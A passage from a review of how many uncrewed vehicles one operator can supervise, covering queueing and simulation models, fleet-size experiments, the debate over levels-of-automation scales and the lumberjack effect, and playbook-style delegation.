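A real fleet may include vehicles that need different amounts of attention. Nehme and Cummings simulated small teams in which an aircraft could go 60 seconds without attention and then needed 10 seconds of it. Each aircraft therefore takes up one-seventh of the operator's time, and three take up 43%. Replacing one aircraft with a boat that can go only 30 seconds raises the total to 54%, while replacing it instead with a communications relay that can go 120 seconds lowers the total to 36%. Adding up these shares extends fan-out to mixed fleets, but it leaves out the order in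 which the operator helps the vehicles.

A discrete-event simulation can include that order. Instead of calculating an average, it goes through a mission from one event to the next. Nehme's version works roughly as follows:

1. For each type of event, the program draws the time of the next one from a range of times that researchers have observed or estimated. A drone might reach a search area, for example, or a threat might appear on its route.
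2. It adds a delay before the operator notices the event. The length of this delay depends on how busy the operator has been.
3. The event joins a queue. A priority rule determines which one the simulated operator handles next.
4. The program draws a handling time. Once the operator has finished, it schedules the vehicle's next request.
5. It records how long vehicles waited, how busy the operator was and how many tasks were completed, and repeats the mission thousands of times.

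To test the model, Nehme had 74 people each supervise five simulated vehicles in a ten-minute online mission. They sent the vehicles to search areas, steered them around threats and looked for objects in camera images. One group had five identical drones. Another had three of these drones and two slower underwater vehicles. A third had two of the drones, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude drone that scouted new areas and needed almost no handling time.

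Nehme first fed each group's event and handling times into the simulation and ran it 5,000 times. The average wait, utilisation and score all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the human results. This is a fairly weak test, because the model was compared with the same data used to build it, but it shows that the sequence of events and queues was plausible.

Nehme then used data from the team with three drones and two underwater vehicles to predict the results for the other two teams. The predictions for five identical drones were again within the confidence intervals. For the most mixed team, the model underestimated how busy people would be and overestimated their score, largely because it didn't account for the slower image searches. This also made the predicted waits too short. But the model assumed that people would often replan routes before searching images, when many did the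 reverse, and this made the predicted waits too long. The two errors happened to offset each other, so the predicted average wait was accurate.

Waits and scores also varied less in the simulation than among real people. Nehme attributes this partly to giving every simulated operator the same priorities. A designer who relied on such a model might predict the average correctly but underestimate how many operators would struggle.

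Donmez and colleagues studied the delay before an operator notices a vehicle, using what appears to be the same 74-person experiment. Nehme and Cummings had assumed that this delay was longest when operators were either very busy or nearly idle, so when their simulation showed performance falling as utilisation rose, the result came partly from that assumption. Donmez and colleagues instead estimated how the delay varies with utilisation from people's actual behaviour, which makes the improvement in their predictions more convincing. They also attributed the delays to inefficient attention, a more cautious description than loss of situation awareness.

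The model by Crandall and colleagues relies even more on logs. At each moment, the software records the state of every vehicle and which one the operator is handling. The simulation uses these records to determine how long the operator takes to choose a vehicle, which one they choose, and how each vehicle behaves with and without attention. Using data from one condition of a 64-person experiment, the model predicted reasonably well how a new interface or more capable vehicles would change performance.

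In a further experiment, Nehme tested some of the design changes that his model recommended, and they brought the predicted benefit. The model also predicted an operator saturation point of about nine vehicles, but Nehme warns that this figure applies only to that simulated mission.

### Why fan-out is an upper limit

Cummings and Mitchell present even their revised formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. Designers can therefore use it more easily to reject a plan than to approve one. If a plan requires 20 drones per operator and the formula gives five, the plan needs changing, but a result of 25 would not show that 20 is safe.

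One reason the formula's estimate can be wrong is that it treats vehicles as independent. The estimate may be too high when a scout drone has to find a target before two others can attack, because a delay to the scout leaves all three idle. It may be too low when vehicles sort out problems among themselves, which reduces the operator's work. The simulation by Crandall and colleagues also treats vehicles as independent, and it assumes that operators deal with them one by one, not in groups.

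The formula also uses a single interaction time for every operator on every day. Olsen and Wood found that some of their early participants were just putting in time to get paid. Fan-out was much higher after they offered prizes, although the robots and the interface were no better.

If vehicles had more capable automation than the simple routes and rules in these studies, neglect times should be longer and the estimates higher. But an operator who rarely has to intervene may take longer to notice when a vehicle needs help.

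### Vehicles that can wait and vehicles that cannot

Because vehicles differ in how much delay they tolerate, the average wait is a poor guide to safety. Cummings and Mitchell give the example of an underwater vehicle that must surface to communicate and can be in serious danger while it waits at the surface. A slow radio link makes such waits longer.

In the simplest queue, the chance that a request waits longer than t minutes is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/s). If an interaction takes one minute on average (s = 1) and the operator is busy 70% of the time (ρ = 0.7), a vehicle that can safely wait five minutes will wait longer than that on about 16% of requests. If a smaller fleet lowers utilisation to 50%, the figure falls to 4%. For a vehicle that can safely wait only 30 seconds, the figures are 60% and 39%, so reducing the fleet is not a realistic solution.

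Giving urgent requests priority shortens their wait but may not eliminate it. In one priority rule that Nehme and Cummings simulated, an urgent request goes to the front of the queue but does not interrupt the current task. An operator who is busy 70% of the time would still be occupied when 70% of urgent requests arrived. A vehicle that cannot wait therefore needs either a safe automatic response, such as stopping or turning back, or an operator who can stop other work immediately. Fan-out is a sensible planning figure only for vehicles that can wait.

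### Sharing vehicles between operators

Several operators can also share one queue, so that whoever is free takes the next request. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci ask whether a team achieves as much as the sum of its members' separate efforts. In their simulation, a rule assigns events to operators according to the team's structure and the current situation.

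Queueing theory gives a strong argument for having operators share a fleet. Suppose two operators each have their own fleet, are busy 70% of the time and take one minute per request. A vehicle waits 2 minutes and 20 seconds on average. If they combine their fleets and either can answer any request, the average wait falls to 58 seconds, because no vehicle has to wait for one operator while the other is free.

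But an operator who takes over an unfamiliar vehicle has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what the previous operator had planned. If this added an average of ten seconds to every request, each operator would be busy 82% of the time and the average wait would return to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Pooling is therefore likely to work best when the vehicles are similar, the requests are simple and the display makes each vehicle's recent history easy to see.

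## Experiments that vary the number of vehicles

The most direct way to find out how many vehicles one person can supervise is to give people different numbers of vehicles and compare their performance. The results are hard to interpret because an extra vehicle usually brings extra tasks, targets or screens, and any of these might cause performance to fall.

### One aircraft or two

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 36 student pilots fly one simulated reconnaissance mission with a single aircraft and another with two. On each of a mission's ten legs, the pilot had to fly to a given point, look for a camouflaged bunker on the way, answer a question about the building at that point, and watch four gauges for system failures. Unnoticed failures disappeared after about 30 seconds.

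The aircraft held its own speed and altitude, so pilots flying by hand only had to set the heading by twisting a joystick. Twelve pilots used this basic version. Another twelve heard their instructions and the failure alarms instead of reading them on the screen. The remaining twelve typed in the coordinates of the next target, and the aircraft flew there in a straight line.

| Result with one aircraft → with two | Basic version | Spoken instructions and alarms | Automatic flight |
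|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| System failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Seconds taken to notice a failure | 7.2 → 10.9 | 3.6 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 11.2 |
| Correct answers about the main targets | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |

Adding a second aircraft mostly hurt the pilots' search for bunkers. They steered two aircraft as accurately as one, and differences in their answers about the main targets were not statistically significant. They apparently prioritized flying and the main targets over the search. An evaluation based only on the main targets would have missed this decline.

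Automation made more difference than the number of aircraft. Pilots with two automatic aircraft found 79% of the bunkers, while pilots steering a single aircraft by hand found 57%. This is partly because hand-flown aircraft strayed off course, and about 30% of the bunkers never came into the camera's view as a result. But among the bunkers that did come into view, pilots who steered by hand found 76% with one aircraft and 52% with two, so steering also seems to have taken attention away from the search.

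Audible alarms removed most of the performance loss from monitoring a second set of gauges, because pilots could hear an alarm while looking elsewhere. The two workstations were more than 30 degrees apart, so a pilot generally had to turn their head to check the other one. Some of the performance loss with a second aircraft therefore came from having a second screen, and a combined display might have reduced it.

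Wickens and colleagues also studied cases where both aircraft needed the pilot at once. On average, pilots took longer to handle two overlapping tasks than they would have taken to do them one after the other. They seem to have switched back and forth when finishing one task first would have been quicker. The main exception was when a failure alarm sounded while the pilot was inspecting a target on the other screen. Pilots then took less time than the two tasks would have taken separately, but there were too few such cases for a statistical test.

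The researchers also suggest, less convincingly, that pilots sped up to cope when a second task arrived on the other aircraft. The sooner it arrived after the first task began, the less time pilots took to finish the first (the correlation was 0.68). But the researchers included only tasks that overlapped. A task that arrives two minutes into another can overlap with it only if the earlier task lasts more than two minutes, so long delays would go with long tasks even if nobody hurried.

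The experiment also tested whether the combined demands of a pilot's tasks could predict performance. The researchers scored each task for how demanding it was and added up the scores of all the tasks active at once. Across the six combinations of equipment and number of aircraft, the totals correlated at 0.93 with the share of bunkers found and at 0.96 with how often pilots asked for their instructions again. The totals predicted the detection of system failures much less well (0.49 for the share noticed and 0.18 for the time taken), because they did not account for the difference between hearing an alarm and having to look for one. Six data points are easy to fit, but the result suggests that the tasks that come with a vehicle matter more than the vehicle itself.

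Motivation also complicates the results. In an earlier one-aircraft experiment by two of the same researchers, pilots who were busy inspecting a target tended to neglect the alarms. In the later experiment, the researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5, and the neglect largely disappeared. They infer that the earlier pilots had chosen to concentrate on one task and could have done more. That is plausible, but neither experiment compared pilots with and without prizes, so other differences between the experiments could explain the change.

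### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

In the missile-retargeting experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles on a two-screen simulator. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves. Participants redirected them to urgent targets that appeared during the mission and also did secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Cummings explains in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that tests of this missile system measured workload and situation awareness by asking participants questions in a chat window. The questions fitted naturally into the job because Navy ships already used chat.

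With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had worse situation awareness. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the limit when they write that people could manage 16 missiles before their performance declined. The experiment supports 12 as the largest number tested that people handled well, with the decline beginning somewhere between 12 and 16. The comparison with air traffic control needs the same correction, because controllers with 17 aircraft did worse than those with 10 or 11.

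Missiles are also a favourable case for one operator supervising many vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, point out that a missile flies fast and only one way, leaving little time or fuel for the operator to do anything except give it a new goal. A reconnaissance drone that stays up for hours, sends back pictures and has to come home would give the operator far more to do.

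### Why the limits run from one to sixteen

Whetten and colleagues found published ratios ranging from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots. To make sense of this spread, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared nine sets of results, eight from simulated uncrewed vehicles and one from air traffic control, and estimated how much of the work the automation did in each.

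In all nine studies, the automation or another pilot handled the second-by-second flying. Operators who still had to steer towards targets or manage the sensors themselves could handle one or two aircraft. The number rose to four or five when the software helped with navigation and suggested actions for the operator to approve. It reached 8 and 12 in the two studies of vehicles with fully automatic navigation.

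The researchers connect the jump to 8 and 12 with management by exception, in which the machine acts unless someone stops it. Their own ratings fit a slightly different explanation. They classed the missile experiment, which had the highest number, as one in which the operator still approved the important decisions but no longer had to plan routes. The ratings were approximate, though, and the researchers assigned them afterwards to studies designed to answer other questions.

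Some of the published limits are also only the largest number that anyone tried. Ruff and colleagues compared one, two and four aircraft, so the "four" listed for them in the comparison is little evidence about whether an operator could supervise five. Cummings and Mitchell always used four. Dunlap (2006) is more informative because it tested four, six and eight combat aircraft whose software proposed targets and routes. Dunlap's final design was limited to four. Under the more automated versions, operators also became so used to accepting the proposals that they attacked more non-targets.

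Researchers also differ in how they define acceptable performance. In most of the studies in the comparison, expert observers judged whether performance was acceptable. Cummings and others instead added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays, using experimental data and an optimisation program. They estimated that the best number was two to four combat aircraft, with significantly worse performance beyond about five. The same curve would give different limits depending on whether the goal is the lowest cost or the largest tolerable fleet.

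Porat and colleagues provide the clearest example of how much the job matters. An operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft when checking their health and status, but an experienced operator could control no more than three when managing their missions and sensors. Better displays and decision aids improved performance but generally did not raise the limit of three. Advertised ratios of 15 to 1 and 3 to 1 might therefore both accurately describe the same system.

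People may also use fewer vehicles than they have. In an easier version of the Brigham Young experiment, participants searched five buildings for bombs with six robots. The eight people who worked alone actively controlled about 3.5 robots on average and found five bombs in 20 minutes. Pairs sharing the same six robots found 3.6 bombs per person, which was not significantly different. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to task saturation, meaning that with only five buildings to search, more activity could not speed up the work much. The result is therefore not evidence of a limit on human attention.

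The order of the conditions can affect the results. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found fleets of more than six drones challenging, but those fleets came in the later phases, so fatigue might have made them seem harder or practice might have made them seem easier. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by varying whether pilots began with one aircraft or two.

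### Commands that multiply with the fleet

One study in the nine-way comparison, by Michael Lewis and others (2006), involved munitions that search a wide area for targets. The operator gave the group a goal, and the munitions coordinated to select which one would carry it out. The researchers suggested that one person could control eight munitions, but this assumed more coordination between vehicles than operational systems had at the time.

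Lewis sorts such systems by how the complexity of commanding them grows as vehicles are added. If a single order can command all the vehicles, the operator's effort stays constant. If each vehicle needs separate orders, the effort grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. If the vehicles depend on one another, it grows faster than that, because the operator also has to coordinate their actions.

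Suppose that giving an order takes 20 seconds and checking whether two interdependent vehicles will get in each other's way takes five seconds per pair. With these invented figures, the three cases diverge quickly.

| Vehicles | Commanded together | Commanded separately | Interdependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 8 | 20 seconds | 160 seconds | 300 seconds |
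| 12 | 20 seconds | 240 seconds | 570 seconds |

If the situation changes enough to require new orders every five minutes, an operator could keep up with 15 independent vehicles but only eight interdependent ones. For vehicles commanded together, the time needed to give orders does not limit their number. These differences arise even though the operator and the interface are equally quick in all three cases. A fan-out figure measured with independent robots could therefore be far too high for robots that have to cooperate.

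Real missions mix these kinds of command. The missiles in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment flew independently, but when an urgent target appeared, the operator had to compare several missiles to find the best one to send. A proper comparison would take longer with more missiles. The operator could keep the work from growing by settling for the first adequate missile.

Grouping vehicles also doesn't remove all the work of managing them individually. One order may send 40 drones across a river as easily as four, but if drones fail independently and at the same rate, a group of 40 will have ten times as many failures. If the operator has to deal with each failure, this part of the work still grows in proportion to the fleet. Group commands help explain how one person could be in charge of the swarm in the 100-robot DARPA exercise, but they work best when the operator can ignore a broken robot.

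### When the number changes during the task

A fleet can change size while someone is supervising it, as vehicles fail, leave for other work or join. Hunt and colleagues studied these changes in two online experiments with drone swarms. One had 16 participants and used swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by two or stayed the same size from one clip to the next. The other had 18 participants and used swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of between 4 and 16.

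In each seven-second clip, one drone vanished from a swarm of drones in four colours, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. The researchers ordered the clips so that every possible change in swarm size appeared equally often. They could then compare, for example, a swarm of 10 that had just shrunk from 12 with one that had been 10 all along.

Workload ratings tended to stay high after small reductions in swarm size. This effect was fairly consistent when the swarm lost two drones, less consistent when it lost four, and absent when it lost eight or more. Ratings tended to stay low after the swarm gained two or four drones.

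The participants' comments fit these ratings only partly. Several described relief when the number of drones dropped, and one said it gave the brain a moment to relax after trying so hard with more drones. The researchers read this as evidence that some of the strain remained, but it could equally describe the strain going away. Few participants said they preferred small increases to large ones. Participants found increases slightly more surprising than decreases, rating them about 2.3 and 1.9 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5.

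Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones in small steps and perhaps use larger changes to "shock" operators out of the lingering workload. Adding drones gradually seems sensible, since large increases also reduced accuracy. The results would favour removing eight drones at once over removing two at a time. But the researchers report averages with standard errors and no significance tests, and small changes had modest effects.

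The task was also small and artificial. Participants could not command the drones, had no mission and watched each swarm for only seven seconds. The experiment therefore cannot show whether workload lingers for minutes or hours after a real fleet shrinks. A participant who guessed the colour would be right about a quarter of the time. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could usually report a missing drone, and that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Their experiment is best understood as a measure of how well people keep track of many moving objects, which is only a small part of supervising vehicles.

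### The experiments side by side

| Study | Numbers compared | Task | Automation | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 1 and 2 aircraft | Fly to targets, search for bunkers, watch gauges | Speed and altitude automatic; heading by hand or automatic | At 2, mainly in the search for bunkers |
| Porat and colleagues | Up to 15 aircraft | Check health and status, or manage missions and sensors | Moderate automation of flight | Above 3 for missions and sensors; up to 15 manageable for status |
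| Dunlap | 4, 6 and 8 combat aircraft | Accept, reject or replace proposed plans | Software proposes targets and routes | No exact point known; the final design stopped at 4 |
| *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* | From 3 to more than 6 drones | Monitor health, analyse sensor data, assign drones | Software groups drones into teams | Harder above 6 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 8, 12 and 16 missiles | Redirect missiles to urgent targets | Flight and navigation automatic | At 16 |
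| Xu and colleagues (FleetScape) | 5, 10 and 15 drones | Supervise the inspection of building walls | Drones fly their own inspection routes | Awareness of finished walls was lower at 15 than at 5 |
| Hunt and colleagues | 4 to 24 drones | Report the colour of a drone that vanished | None for the participant to control | After sudden increases of 8 or more |

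## Levels of automation and the experiments that test them

Operators in the fleet-size experiments could handle more vehicles when software did more of the navigating and planning. Researchers usually describe how much a system's software does as its level of automation. They have proposed several scales and disagree about whether a system's level predicts how well its operator will perform.

### Three frameworks and one drone strike

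The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels:

1. The human decides what to do and hands the job to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps to work out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the human may or may not take it.
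5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and gives the human enough time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

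At the time, people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the list was a response to that view and was never intended as guidance for designers.

In 1999, Mica Endsley and David Kaber defined ten levels of automation by whether the human, the computer or both perform each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In "batch processing", for example, the human generates the options and selects one, and the computer implements it.

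Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single level of automation with a profile that gives a separate level to each of four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting). Designers are supposed to judge a profile mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and manual skills, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

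Suppose a drone is looking for a missile launcher to attack. The three frameworks would classify three versions of this task roughly as follows.

| Version of the strike | Sheridan and Verplank | Endsley and Kaber | Gathering / analysing / deciding / acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator finds the launcher on camera and plans the attack, and the drone flies it | 1 | Batch processing (3) | Low / low / low / high |
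| Software finds and identifies the launcher and proposes an attack, which the drone carries out if the operator approves | 5 | Blended decision making (6) | High / high / medium / high |
| The same, but the drone attacks after 30 seconds unless the operator objects | 6 | Supervisory control (9), in a narrower sense than usual | High / high / high / high |

Replacing approval with a veto raises the system by one level on the first scale and by three on the second, so the numbers only rank systems within a scale. The 1978 scale also assigns level 5 both to a system in which the operator identifies the launcher by eye and the software only chooses which drone to send, and to one in which the operator approves a fully automated proposal. The four-stage model separates these systems, which matters a great deal in a strike because the first operator has looked at the target, while the second may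 have seen only a label on a map.

### Consent and exception

The second version of the strike, where the drone waits for approval, is called management by consent, and the third is called management by exception. If the operator is distracted, the system still acts under management by exception but not under management by consent.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated target-acquisition task. Twelve people controlled one, two or four aircraft. The software's advice was always correct for one group and correct 95% of the time for another. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two. People's ratings of their workload, awareness and trust depended on the combination of automation level and the other conditions. The study is only modest evidence for management by consent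 because it had so few participants.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also supports having a human make the strike decision. Pilots worked manually, with full automation, or with a computer that located and identified the target but left weapon release to them. They tracked least accurately in the manual condition, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers conclude that pilots should keep control of weapon release because it improves performance, which is separate from the moral argument.

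Management by consent becomes harder to sustain as the fleet grows. Suppose each drone proposes a new action every five minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to review it properly. Ten drones would need 40 seconds of review per minute, and twenty would need 80. With twenty drones, management by consent would force some to circle while they waited for an answer. Under management by exception, where a drone acts unless the operator vetoes the action within 30 seconds, they would all act on time. But the operator could still review only three proposals a minute, so at least a quarter of the actions would go ahead without a full review.

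### What more automation did in 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, automated a later stage, or both. They expected more automation to help people while it worked but leave them worse off when it failed, a pattern they called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

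The experiments measured different things, from decision accuracy to the time taken to find a fault. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the ranks that runs from −1 to 1. If three increasingly automated systems produced three increasingly good results, tau would be 1. If only the most automated system produced a better result than the others, tau would be 0.82. The ranks reflect whether a difference was statistically significant, so a significant gain of one second counts as much as one of a minute.

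| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no effect, 1 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

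The benefit for routine performance is much better established than the other three effects. The results for workload and awareness were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance and varied considerably between experiments. Workload results are also inconsistent in driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find that partial automation leads to a poor level of workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

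The meta-analysis's most influential finding is that performance after a breakdown suffers more when automation helps to choose an action. Six experiments compared automation of this kind with automation that only gathered or analysed information. In those experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, and recommend that people stay involved in deciding and acting wherever they might have to take over.

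The explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, two of the meta-analysis's four authors, worked on both. It is therefore sensible for designers to be careful at the boundary between analysis and decision, but other laboratories would need to find the same drop before anyone could treat it as established.

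### The dispute over expert operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately and found that most of the correlations were zero. Routine performance improved with automation among airline pilots but got worse among military personnel who were routing drones without relevant expertise. They concluded that the meta-analysis may be useful for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but provides little support for predictions about complex work.

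Four experiments are too few to establish that experts are immune. The drone-routing experiment had only six participants, and Endsley points out that they tended to respond more slowly under higher automation when it was unreliable, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). In this method, a correlation of zero means that an experiment found no reliable difference, which is common in small experiments even when a difference exists.

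Jamieson and Skraaning had also tested the idea in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of licensed operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported that situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the predicted effect. It found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

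Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer support did not. Software that helps people to manage faults might well improve their response to a fault in the plant.
- The awareness measure asked crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
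- The crews' own ratings suggested that they had more difficulty staying involved under higher automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

The objection about the crews' ratings has some statistical support. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) give results for what appears to be the same experiment. The increase in awareness was borderline (p = 0.05), while the change in the crews' ratings was much clearer (F(3,63) = 5.12, p ≈ 0.003). They respond that similar methods had produced the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory, and that the awareness measure had worked well in a study of teamwork.

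Endsley agrees with most of these objections but not the first, because automation is often inadequate when something else in the system breaks. She adds that the awareness questions came at the end of each scenario, when the crews might have already worked out what had happened. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so after the first one, crews were probably expecting it. The crews also had no competing task. People with high automation can use their free time to watch it, but when they have other work, their attention tends to go there.

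This last point matters most for fleets, because an operator with ten drones always has competing tasks. So the nuclear result is weak evidence that one person could supervise many vehicles under high automation without losing awareness. But it does show that the effect may be smaller, or absent, when trained crews use automation to work through a single procedure together.

Endsley also cites real accidents as evidence that experts are vulnerable. In a published review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, she classified 58% as involving reduced awareness or operators who were out of the loop, meaning they were no longer following what the automation was doing. The cases show that this happens to professional pilots, but not that it becomes more likely at higher levels of automation, which would require comparing accident rates across levels.

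Jamieson and Skraaning's other studies are more exploratory. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped when systems failed. Experts reviewed the records and identified 17 cases where operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but closer analysis did not show the expected decline in performance. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but contrary to predictions they had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure.

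### Should anyone use the scales?

Some critics think the problem lies in the idea of a level, so better experiments would not help. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, arguing that they drew attention to the computer and away from how it and the operator work together. A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues objected to treating autonomy as a single dimension. They distinguished a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom to direct itself. A drone might be able to fly through a storm unaided, for example, but have no authority to choose where it goes.

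Practitioners have had similar difficulties. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had begun with rigid levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations, which do not fall into a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone was finding the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

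A system's level of automation can be difficult to determine. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic plant scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classifications by counting how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how often operators took over from them by hand. Different formulas gave such different answers that they could justify almost any classification. The problem may be the difficulty of reducing a whole plant to one number, which the four-stage model was designed to avoid. But a plant or a fleet runs many functions at once, so a separate four-level profile may be needed for each function.

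David Kaber, who helped create one of the scales, accepts much of the criticism. In a 2018 article, he acknowledged that individual experiments give inconsistent results and that existing models may not describe how people behave in complex systems. He proposes studying how people respond to different levels of automation and using the results to build more detailed frameworks, an approach he also summarises in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019). He would keep the present scales in the meantime because they are convenient and nobody has offered designers anything better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model that predicts poorly could lead to unsafe designs, and that more detail won't help if the underlying concept is wrong.

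Christopher Wickens, who worked on both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, is more optimistic. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplify it in some respects and elaborate it in others. Endsley defends the lumberjack effect as probabilistic. On this view, automation raises the chance that people will be out of the loop, and factors such as competing tasks, training and display design also raise or lower that chance, so a few experiments without the effect would not refute it. But as the model includes more factors, a designer can conclude less from the level of automation alone.

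The scales are probably more useful for describing automation than for predicting operator performance. It is important for a commander to know that a drone will attack unless somebody objects within 30 seconds. Calling the drone "level 6" adds little to that description and doesn't justify a forecast of how well the operator will do.

### Scales for newer systems

In 2025, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang extended the idea of levels to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Their five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. The approver's role is close to management by consent, although the agent asks about only some of its actions. An observer can mostly only watch the agent or switch it off.

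A scale of this kind describes what a system is allowed to do more than how it behaves. Retraining a learned system can change which situations it handles well without changing its level of automation, so an operator's experience with the old version may be misleading. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested this, since the most recent is from around 2013.

Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, also relies on the older findings, describing the trade-offs reported in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues as clear and mentioning intermediate levels of automation as a way to reduce them. The meta-analysis found no safe middle level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, although the risk was probably fairly low as long as people still took part in choosing actions.

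### What a level says about the number of vehicles

A higher level of automation should allow one person to supervise more vehicles, because the vehicles can go longer without attention and need less of it. Cummings and Mitchell expected automation to reduce waiting as well, since computers usually decide faster than people. But they warned that operators might lose awareness and then be unable to tell whether the automation was working correctly in an unfamiliar situation.

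Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four aircraft shows why it is misleading to assign a single level of automation to a whole system. They kept navigation at an intermediate level throughout and varied the support for scheduling and weapons, so the operator was still needed for rerouting even when the weapons fired automatically. Automating a task further will do little to increase the number of vehicles one operator can supervise if that task takes up little of the operator's time.

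Two systems with the same level of automation for every task can require very different amounts of attention. Suppose the drones in two fleets all act by consent. In one fleet, each drone works for ten minutes before it needs an approval that takes ten seconds. The basic fan-out formula gives 600/10 + 1 = 61 drones. In the other fleet, each drone works for two minutes and then needs a minute of careful review, which gives 120/60 + 1 = 3 drones. To estimate how many drones one person could supervise, a designer needs to know how often decisions arise, how long a proper review takes and how long each drone can safely wait, none of which can be worked out from the level of automation.

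## Delegating to groups of vehicles through plays and automated planners

In team sports, a captain can direct the whole team with a single order by calling a play, a named pattern of action that every player already knows. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to uncrewed combat aircraft. At the time, each drone flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers. The work was part of a DARPA programme that aimed to have one person control at least five combat aircraft in a realistic simulation.

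Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that delegation requires a list of tasks that the operator and the software share, arranged in a hierarchy so that people can give orders at different levels. Their system, Playbook, depends on such a list. In a simplified example, a ground attack consists of flying to the objective, attacking the target and flying back. Suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, but a plan that includes it must use artillery, a decoy or an extra attack. Tasks also have blanks to fill in, such as a location or a start time.

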